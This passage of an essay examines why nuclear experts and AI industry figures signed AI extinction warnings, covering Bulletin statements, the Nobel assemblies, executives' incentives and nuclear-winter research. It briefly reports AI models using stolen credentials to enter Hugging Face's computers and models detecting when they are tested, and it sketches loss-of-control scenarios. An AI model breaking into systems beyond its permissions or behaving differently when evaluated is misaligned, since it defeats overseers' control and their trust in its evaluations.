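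Software does need some route into the physical world, but the board assumed that people would decide which routes to open. The incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 weakens this assumption. The company's models used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's computers, and nobody had decided to give them access. The incident shows that a list of the connections people have approved may leave out some that a capable system can make for itself. It does not show that an AI system could reach weapons or power stations, because those computers did not control either.

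By January 2026 the board had moved the Clock from 90 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. It gave nuclear, climatic, biological and political reasons as well as technological ones, so the move does not measure concern about AI alone. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) opens by listing "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among "other apocalyptic dangers". The dangers from AI it then describes are pathogens designed with AI's help, the growing use of AI in armed forces, and disinformation that makes it harder for governments to deal with other threats. The Bulletin's accompanying *Disruptive technologies* (2026) adds the danger of relying too heavily on systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, even when a human makes the final decision.

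The board's 2026 statement mentioned neither superintelligence nor loss of control, although the board had at least reported the dispute about existential risk in 2024 and AI systems had become far more capable since then. The board does not avoid speculative dangers in general, since the same statement discusses at length mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Nobody has yet made such organisms, and scientists have described them as a possible threat to all life on Earth. The more likely explanation for the omission is that the members still disagree about AI, as Mecklin had described, and that a statement from the whole board contains only what they can all accept.

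The board's requests were also much narrower than those of the letter Bronson signed. It asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for AI in their militaries, above all in nuclear command and control, and it asked governments to reduce the chance that anyone uses AI to create biological threats, but it did not ask for a pause. Bronson's listing on the 2023 letter as "President, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists" therefore did not show that the organisation was willing to make the same requests.

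### Eight signatories with a nuclear background

The Center for AI Safety lists at least eight signatories whose work has some connection with nuclear weapons or nuclear energy, little more than 1 percent of the names. The list gives only their titles, which are little guide to what they have worked on.

| Signatory | Position on the list | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Hellman | Professor emeritus of electrical engineering, Stanford | Public-key cryptography, and later the risk that nuclear deterrence fails |
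| Alan Robock | Distinguished professor of climate science, Rutgers | Climate modelling, including nuclear winter |
| Angela Kane | Vice president, International Institute for Peace; former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs | International diplomacy and disarmament |
| Andy Weber | Council on Strategic Risks; former US Assistant Secretary of Defense | Defence programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
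| Allison Macfarlane | Former chairman, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Disposal of nuclear waste and regulation of civilian reactors |
| Christine Parthemore | Chief executive, Council on Strategic Risks | Policy on nuclear and other strategic weapons |
| Carl Robichaud | Programme officer for nuclear weapons, Longview Philanthropy | Grants to reduce nuclear danger |
| Ju Li | Professor of nuclear science and of materials science, MIT | Materials, including those for reactors and batteries |

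These eight people know very different things. Robock studies what happens to the climate and to harvests after a nuclear war. Kane and Weber know how governments negotiate over weapons and guard them. Macfarlane has regulated the nuclear power industry, where an accident can harm people far from the plant. Li works in a nuclear field, but his research is on materials and gives him no special knowledge of war or disarmament. Hellman is the only one whose main career was in computing, and his field was cryptography, not machine learning.

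The list does not record why people signed. Kane may have been thinking of loss of control or of AI in weapons, but Schneier signed the same sentence without fearing extinction, so it would be unsafe to assume Kane held either belief. The signatures of these eight are therefore most useful as evidence that people in the nuclear field considered the warning respectable enough to join.

Others in the field objected to the comparison. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), criticises attempts to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It says this encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race, and that AI's threat is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. The objection fits the *Newsweek* headline but does not quite fit the CAIS sentence,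 which puts AI beside nuclear war as a priority without describing how fast or by what means AI would do harm.

### Why people in the nuclear field took up AI

Their own traditions gave them a reason to speak. Rabinowitch wrote more than a hundred leading articles for the Bulletin, urging scientists to take part in the public questions their discoveries raised. In 2016 Bronson spoke of Rabinowitch's worry about the "Pandora's box of modern science" (Nuclear Museum, *Rachel Bronson’s Interview*). The Bulletin still says scientists have a special responsibility because they produce the advances, and Pugwash has always counted the ethics of science among its concerns.

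This tradition fits Hinton better than Robock. Hinton, like the Manhattan Project's scientists, helped create the technology that worries him. Robock and Kane did not help create AI, so the tradition covers them only if the duty extends to people who have experience of a similar danger. The tradition also cannot explain the timing, since the Bulletin had held this view for 77 years before Bronson signed a letter about AI.

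The tradition also does not settle which warnings deserve support. When Goudarzi criticised developers for sounding the alarm about their own systems, *Columbia Journalism Review* asked how this differed from the Manhattan Project veterans who had founded the Bulletin. One difference is that those veterans were not selling bombs while they warned about them. Rotblat had gone further and left the project in December 1944, a break that the head of an AI company does not make by signing a warning and going back to work. The Nuclear Museum connects Rotblat's departure to the discovery that Germany was not close to building a bomb, though it describes his grounds of conscience as "ostensible".

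By 2023 people in the nuclear field had also spent years working on other dangers. Mecklin estimated in 2020 that about 40 percent of the Bulletin's work was on nuclear risk and 40 percent on climate. The third area was "disruptive technologies", including AI, which the Bulletin treated as making the other two dangers worse. Weber's post at the Pentagon had covered chemical and biological programmes, and Robock is a climate scientist. Their work already involved thinking about more than one way civilisation might collapse. This wide remit, which Bronson and Goudarzi shared, explains why someone would have a view on AI but not which view they would take.

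In February 2024, signatories of a letter from the Future of Life Institute and the Elders, Nelson Mandela's group of former leaders, asked world leaders to restart nuclear arms control talks, agree on a pandemic treaty and pay for the move away from fossil fuels. On AI, they asked only for a start on the global governance that would make it a force for good and not a runaway risk. Because the letter covered several dangers, an arms control expert might have signed it for the nuclear request alone. So although the signatures are good evidence that people see these problems as connected, they are weak evidence of how dangerous any signatory considers AI.

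Personal connections explain more about who was invited. The Future of Life Institute works on both nuclear war and advanced AI, according to TIME's *Max Tegmark*, and three of its leaders, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky, wrote an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that is filed under both subjects. The Institute gave Robock an award in 2022 for his work on nuclear winter. Weber and Parthemore belong to the same organisation. Robichaud's employer, Longview Philanthropy, advises donors on AI and nuclear weapons.

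The nuclear field is small, and its members were closely connected before AI became one of its subjects. An organiser who knows a few of them can soon reach most of the others. Ruth Adams took part in thirty Pugwash meetings, edited the Bulletin and later directed a programme on peace and security at the MacArthur Foundation. There, in 1987, she hired Kennette Benedict, who later led the Bulletin. Benedict told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) that she had learned much about nuclear weapons from Adams and from scientists the foundation funded, including through Pugwash. Rabinowitch's son Victor also joined the foundation.

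These connections are good evidence of how the statements reached people, but they do not mean that funders bought the signatures. The Institute's award honoured research that Robock had done over decades, and the sentence he signed the following year came from a different organisation, the Center for AI Safety. A grant could matter more than an award because a researcher may hope for another grant. A fair test would take nuclear researchers who were invited to sign and compare how often those with and without money from funders concerned about AI did so. Without that comparison, the connections are poor evidence of why people agreed to sign.

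The reason closest to the work of nuclear-risk scientists and organisations is AI's entry into nuclear forces. In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin's board cited the head of US Strategic Command, who had said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear use but that AI might become part of the systems that support that decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues, however, that researchers and policymakers are fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats.

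But neither of the 2023 texts mentions AI in nuclear command. The pause letter does not mention nuclear weapons at all, and the CAIS sentence names nuclear war only as a comparison. Bronson or Weber may have signed because of AI in nuclear command, but connections and a wide remit are probably better explanations for the 2023 signatures. The military use of AI became central only when nuclear organisations began to write the statements themselves.

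### The Nobel laureates in Chicago and Rome

From 14 to 16 July 2025, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met at the University of Chicago to discuss how to prevent nuclear war. The physics laureates Brian Schmidt and David Gross and the Chicago physicist Daniel Holz first proposed the meeting, according to Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025). The hosts included the Bulletin and Pugwash. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) traces the idea for the meeting to a declaration that laureates issued in 2024 on the German island of Mainau. An earlier group had warned about nuclear weapons there in 1955, within days of Russell's press conference.

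Not everyone at the meeting signed the final declaration, which UChicago News attributes to 13 laureates and 40 nuclear experts. In it, the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) described nuclear war as the only challenge "that could end civilization in an afternoon". One of its many paragraphs was about AI. The signatories referred to AI's "unprecedented and serious risks" and asked states to discuss them. They also asked nuclear-armed states to keep meaningful human control over their weapons and to allow more time to check whether a warning of attack is real. Because humans make mistakes too, they wanted at least two people involved in any decision to use nuclear force.

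People who study nuclear war are qualified to judge all of this. They did not need a view on superintelligence to see that a leader with only minutes to decide might trust a faulty computer. They also did not ask developers to change how they build AI.

A year later, from 14 to 16 July 2026, more than 200 people met at Castel Gandolfo, the Pope's summer residence near Rome. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations among them. Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) credits the initiative to the organisers of the Chicago assembly and to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that the participants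 also included AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that the meeting followed an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV on AI and human dignity.

The participants adopted the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). They wrote that "we are embarking on an equally dangerous AI race" while the nuclear race is worsening. They also strengthened an earlier demand for human control of nuclear weapons, saying that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch and that states should agree on a treaty prohibiting "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They added that nuclear states should review how vulnerable their forces are to unauthorised control or manipulation by AI.

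Unlike the Chicago signatories, the participants in Rome also made demands of AI developers. They wanted companies to publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour and to be liable if the models do not follow them. They said no organisation should start fully automated recursive self-improvement unless it can monitor and stop the process. They also asked governments, companies and international organisations to make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development possible through shared verification and through evaluations inside and outside the companies.

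The condition on self-improvement comes closest to the fear of losing control, but as worded it would be easy to evade. A company could keep one employee to approve each step and say the process was not fully automated. It could also claim to have an adequate off switch, because the declaration names nobody to check. The declaration is also cautious about a slowdown. It asks for the arrangements that would make one possible but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two weeks later, employees of the frontier developers asked for much the same in *Pacing the Frontier*. The nuclear organisations had moved towards a position that many people inside the AI industry already held.

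Participants differed in what they emphasised. IPPNW's blog presented the assembly mainly as a call to abolish nuclear weapons, and noted the risks of AI second. Karen Hallberg, the secretary general of Pugwash, compared the moment with the dawn of the nuclear age in her opening speech. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* quotes her as saying that AI without effective governance could "magnify global risks", which is close to the Bulletin's older view that AI makes other dangers worse. Holz went further at the closing press conference, saying that AI is "a technology we do not understand" and is developing faster than humans can comprehend. The January statement of the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, which he chairs, had contained no such warning, so this was another case of one person saying more than the organisation had agreed to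 say.

Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report in *AI for peace* that more than a dozen laureates signed the declaration in Rome on 16 July. Roughly as many signed in Chicago, but the Rome text asks much more of AI companies. Schmidt told Clarke that bringing the two groups together had clarified the risk. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, called the declaration a useful starting point whose value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules. To write the treaty, governments would first have to agree on which uses of AI in nuclear command are reckless.

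## What technologists know and what they stand to gain

Many of the technologists who warn about AI own, run or work for the companies that develop it. This can give them knowledge that a disarmament official or a climate scientist lacks, but it also gives people a reason to doubt their motives.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

In October 2014 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". In January 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That month Bill Gates told Reddit users that he was concerned about superintelligence, though he expected machines to be helpful for some decades first. In February Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued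 existence. In March Steve Wozniak told the *Australian Financial Review* that the future was "scary and very bad for people". By June he had decided that robots would probably look after us the way we look after pets.

None of the four ran an AI company at the time. Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind, but said he invested to keep an eye on the technology, not for the return. Their warnings are therefore hard to explain as advertisements. But the four also had little evidence, because nobody had yet built a system that showed the dangers they described. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even in 2023, models were too weak to deceive or manipulate people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

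In December 2015 Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI, partly because of the danger they had described. Dario Amodei worked there before leaving to found Anthropic. All three men learned far more about AI by building it, and they came to run companies whose success depends on what the public and governments believe about it.

### Four positions

The heads of frontier developers can see unreleased models, failed safety tests and how much of the next model's development the current one is doing. In September 2026 Amodei gave two such observations as his reasons for wanting to slow down. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that other companies, including his own, had had milder incidents like the one in which OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's computers.

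Outsiders can now check part of what technologists know. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

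A warning can make a company's product look powerful, lead to rules that burden smaller rivals, and help with hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He offers this as evidence that competition can reward caution, but his account also means that a reputation for caution is worth money. But a chief executive who warns may also bring about rules that delay his own products. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, though his position still depended on its success. Demis Hassabis runs a division of Google, which earns most of its income from advertising, so he probably gains less from publicity about AI than Altman or Amodei does.

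Musk's interest in March 2023 was different. He incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the Future of Life Institute's letter, and announced it in July. So when he called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, he was starting a company that had no such system. A pause would have held OpenAI back while he hired staff and bought chips. This does not prove he signed for that reason, since he had been warning about AI for nine years. But most readers of the letter could not take the company into account, because he had not yet announced it.

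Musk now has his own frontier AI developer and knows its systems firsthand. He endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow. He said companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would cost his company some sales but not affect its research.

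Wozniak, who signed the letters of 2015 and 2023 and the superintelligence statement of 2025, has no inside access to an AI laboratory. He gains at most attention and risks very little, so there is little reason to doubt his sincerity, but also little reason to think he has seen anything others have not. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects to warnings from such outsiders for this reason. Gates is better informed, since OpenAI showed him an early version of GPT-4 in 2022, months before its release. He also made his fortune at Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so he can have a stake in AI without a leading role in it.

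Employees work with unreleased systems every day and hear what their managers say in private. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, told Axios that models now detect when they are being tested. He called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Employees usually own shares or expect to, so they gain if a warning makes their company look powerful and lose if it leads to a ban. They can also lose their jobs. Former employees can speak more freely, but what they know goes out of date within months, and many keep their shares.

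### Advertising and regulatory capture

The linguist Emily Bender told KQED that since 1955 people have used the term "artificial intelligence" to sell the idea of "some magic do-everything technology" and so obtain money, first from research funders and the military and now largely from venture capitalists. In *The AI Con*, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna write that people concerned with humanity's future should be building political will to cut carbon emissions. Instead, in a passage quoted by Eye magazine, they see "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that consume more and more energy. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) also criticised a panel on AI's existential threat hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders.

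Bender and Hanna are right to compare what people say with what they do. But the comparison counts only against people who build large models, and neither Sanders nor his panellist Max Tegmark sells one. The advertising objection also depends on AI being much weaker than its sellers suggest. That was easier to argue in late 2024, when their book went to press, than it is now that AI models have broken into another company's computers.

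Regulatory capture occurs when a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of fear-mongering as part of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed the company for state rules that he said were hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains that only wealthy, established companies could afford to comply with heavy rules, so new ones would fail early.

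This is plausible for rules that cover every developer. It is less plausible for rules that cover only frontier developers, as Amodei proposes, because start-ups that train small models would not have to follow them, though start-ups that hoped to reach the frontier would.

In September 2026 Sacks proposed a test of Anthropic's and OpenAI's sincerity. He wrote that the two companies "are the frontier" and could slow down without anyone's permission (post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He added that they had selfish reasons to do so, since they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers prefer reliable products. The challenge is reasonable, but Sacks also told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence while mocking the idea that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might need to be suspended for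 them. Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

Neither objection applies to people like Alan Robock and Angela Kane, who gain no customers if the public fears AI, or to people who gave something up to speak, like Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks motives should usually stay out of the discussion. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price therefore treats attacks on the motives of people who warn as mostly noise, which good procedures filter out "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice". His example is the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the supplier Thiokol warned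 that cold could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

Price's exception is important here. The Thiokol engineers were more credible because they were warning against the wishes of their managers and their biggest customer. By the same reasoning, a chief executive whose company might profit from a warning is less credible, so his interest is relevant when judging his advice.

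### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from real problems such as biased software and misinformation. Price answered that people can care about both kinds of risk. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested whether they do.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, except for a control group that read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.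 All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The P-value in brackets is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1: 3,000 in the US | Study 2: 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Study 3: 4,800 in the US |
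|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
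| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If the warnings distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms would fall. Only one rating fell, in Study 2, and the drop just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce the drop. In every group of Study 3, including those who had read about extinction, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

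This is good evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions after five headlines, not after years of news coverage. They also did not measure how legislators divide their time or how funders divide their money, and distracting those groups could do more damage than distracting newspaper readers.

Campaigners have a separate reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They argue that people become more concerned when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, and that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement.

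### How an interest changes the weight of a warning

A speaker's interest affects how much a warning should change our minds, and probability theory shows by how much. Suppose we want to know whether an insider has seen alarming evidence. The odds that they have, once they warn us, are:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warns, if the evidence is alarming) ÷ P(warns, if it is not)

In a hypothetical example, we think at first that there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that each of three speakers has seen alarming evidence. A professor with no stake would warn 60 percent of the time if she had seen such evidence and 10 percent of the time if she had not. She is 6 times as likely to warn in the first case, so her warning multiplies the odds by 6 and raises the probability to 60 percent. An executive whose company profits from warnings would warn 90 percent of the time with alarming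 evidence and 45 percent without it. His ratio is 2, so his warning raises the probability to only 33 percent. An employee who would lose her job for warning would do so 30 percent of the time with alarming evidence and 2 percent without it. Her ratio is 15, so her warning raises the probability to 79 percent.

The executive's warning is weaker evidence than the others, but it still supports what he says. If he would warn equally often whatever he had seen, the ratio would be 1 and we would learn nothing from him. His warning would be evidence of safety only if he were more likely to warn when there was no danger, and accusing him of that goes much further than accusing him of self-interest. His self-interest also doesn't affect evidence that others can check, such as METR's measurements.

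With the same numbers, silence inside a company is not very reassuring. The employee would keep quiet 70 percent of the time even if she had seen something alarming, so her silence lowers the probability only from 20 to about 15 percent.

Actions can be more informative than words because they can require greater sacrifice. A sacrifice counts only if it goes beyond what the person would have given up anyway for commercial reasons, and only if outsiders can confirm it. Even a large sacrifice shows only that the speaker is sincere, since people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

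### The warnings of 2026

Most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, gave up little by signing it. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Amodei and several of his co-founders, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the company's leadership.

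Some signatories also had doubts about the request. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented in *Pacing the Frontier* that he wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. thezvi admired how the wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. The letter is still good evidence that many insiders expect automated AI research to speed up soon.

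Coxon's resignation on 8 September cost him more. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that executives voice fears in private that they tone down for the press. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* also quotes his complaint that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Anthropic employees received no shares until they had worked there for six months, and he left after four. If he had stayed two more months, he would have owned shares at about the time the company went public. He told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

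His sacrifice makes it hard to call the warning a marketing stunt, but he claimed less than the headlines suggest. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but worried that pressure to race would make it do so. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He had seen models recognise when they were being tested and heard colleagues call the next year or two "crunch time". His warning was a forecast about future systems, and giving up his shares does not show that the forecast is accurate.

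Colleagues confirmed what Coxon said about their beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Nautilus reports that Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, said he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Unlike Coxon, who had already given something up, Thomas was describing a hypothetical sacrifice. Staff who reply publicly to a famous resignation are not a random sample of the company, so we cannot tell from their replies how common the belief is.

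Four days later Amodei called for a slower pace in a plan with three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries and their developers would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised to match it. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The later steps were therefore meant to put Anthropic at little disadvantage to its rivals, and they depended on governments that did not want them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". The evaluators matter because they can give outsiders a way to check what the company does later.

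A company's lobbying can also be compared with its leaders' public statements. That autumn someone gave the press a draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, who himself fears extinction from AI, objected that the bill would override state laws without setting a very strong federal standard in return. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legal language. He also promised to revise the section on state law. His explanation is reasonable for an unfinished draft, but it also means the company had asked Congress for less than Amodei was asking for in public.

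Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters that day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work. Amodei wanted a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. For now, Anthropic would try waiting 14 days.

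This was partly what Sacks had asked for, since the company slowed down without waiting for permission. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it had recently chosen to delay training a model by more than a month, so the announcement may have added little to a decision already made. The blog accepts that the delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released its new commercial models on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

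Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, so it had no visible cost to shareholders at the time. The rise does not show that the delay was good for business, because funds that follow the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day whatever he wrote.

Other critics thought he had asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has proposed a bill with Sanders to ban superintelligence outright. Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. A longer delay would give competitors more time to catch up, so an extension would be stronger evidence of his sincerity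 than the first six weeks, especially if the evaluators inside the company could confirm it.

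## Which parts of an extinction scenario nuclear knowledge can test

Signatories such as Alan Robock and Angela Kane have nothing to gain from a warning, but they can still be badly informed. Their fields cover only part of what would have to happen for AI to kill everyone.

An extinction scenario has four parts: a capable AI system exists, people lose control of it, it obtains a means of mass killing, and nobody survives. The usual argument for extinction also has four steps, but this version groups misalignment and failed correction under loss of control, and splits the lethal step in two because obtaining a weapon and killing the last survivor are very different tasks.

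| Link | What a nuclear specialist can judge |
|---|---|
| A capable AI system exists | Nothing that follows from nuclear work |
| People lose control of it | Nothing that follows from nuclear work |
| It obtains a means of mass killing | Whether it could bring about the use of nuclear weapons, but not whether it could make a pathogen |
| Nobody survives | Whether anyone would survive a nuclear war, but not whether anyone would survive an engineered pandemic |

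Few people in the nuclear field can judge both of the last two links. Andy Weber's Pentagon experience is relevant to the third, and Robock's climate research to the fourth.

If people use AI as a weapon, the second link is not needed, because a human supplies the intent. The last two links stay the same, so nuclear knowledge is about as useful for judging misuse as for judging a system that has escaped control.

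### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear explosions over a city start fires kilometres away. Where there is enough fuel, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose strong column of rising hot air carries up smoke containing black carbon, or soot. Rain removes most particles from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, stays there for years, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

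Soot also rises because it absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it. The warm air lifts the soot, spreads it around the world and keeps it aloft for more than a decade, as *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains. The ground below becomes cold, dark and dry, which scientists call nuclear winter.

Scientists have seen part of this happen in forest fires. Fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 produced up to a million tonnes of smoke, which rose into the stratosphere as the sun heated it and stayed there for months. This supports the mechanism but doesn't test it at the scale of a war. The smoke contained at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, and even the smallest war that researchers usually model would produce 250 times as much.

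Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) made the best-known estimate of the famine that would follow. They ran a climate model for six amounts of soot, fed the results into models of crops and fisheries, and worked out how many calories each country would have left. The table gives three of the six cases.

| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
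|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the world's cropland cools by up to 14.8°C, and three to four years later crops yield about 90 percent fewer calories than before. Famine then kills many more people than the bombs do, mostly in countries that took no part in the fighting.

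These figures depend on what people do after the war. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food, that all stored food is gone after the first year, and that half the grain now fed to livestock goes to people. They also assumed that each country keeps as many people alive as it can by giving them just enough food to live on, and gives the others none.

*Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a submission to a United Nations panel, cites work by Rivers and colleagues that makes the opposite assumptions. If trade continued and countries quickly switched to foods that need little sunlight, they might prevent many or even all of the famine deaths. That seems very optimistic, since Jehn also cites research showing that even smaller nuclear wars would severely disrupt trade. Deaths could also exceed Xia and colleagues' estimate of five billion, which leaves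 out radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

### The dispute over soot

All of this depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and scientists' estimates of that differ widely. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups that modelled such a war. Mills and colleagues, from an American climate research centre and two universities, one of them Robock's, concluded that it would cause a global nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues, working at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires in detail in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018) and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for the weather to remove it.

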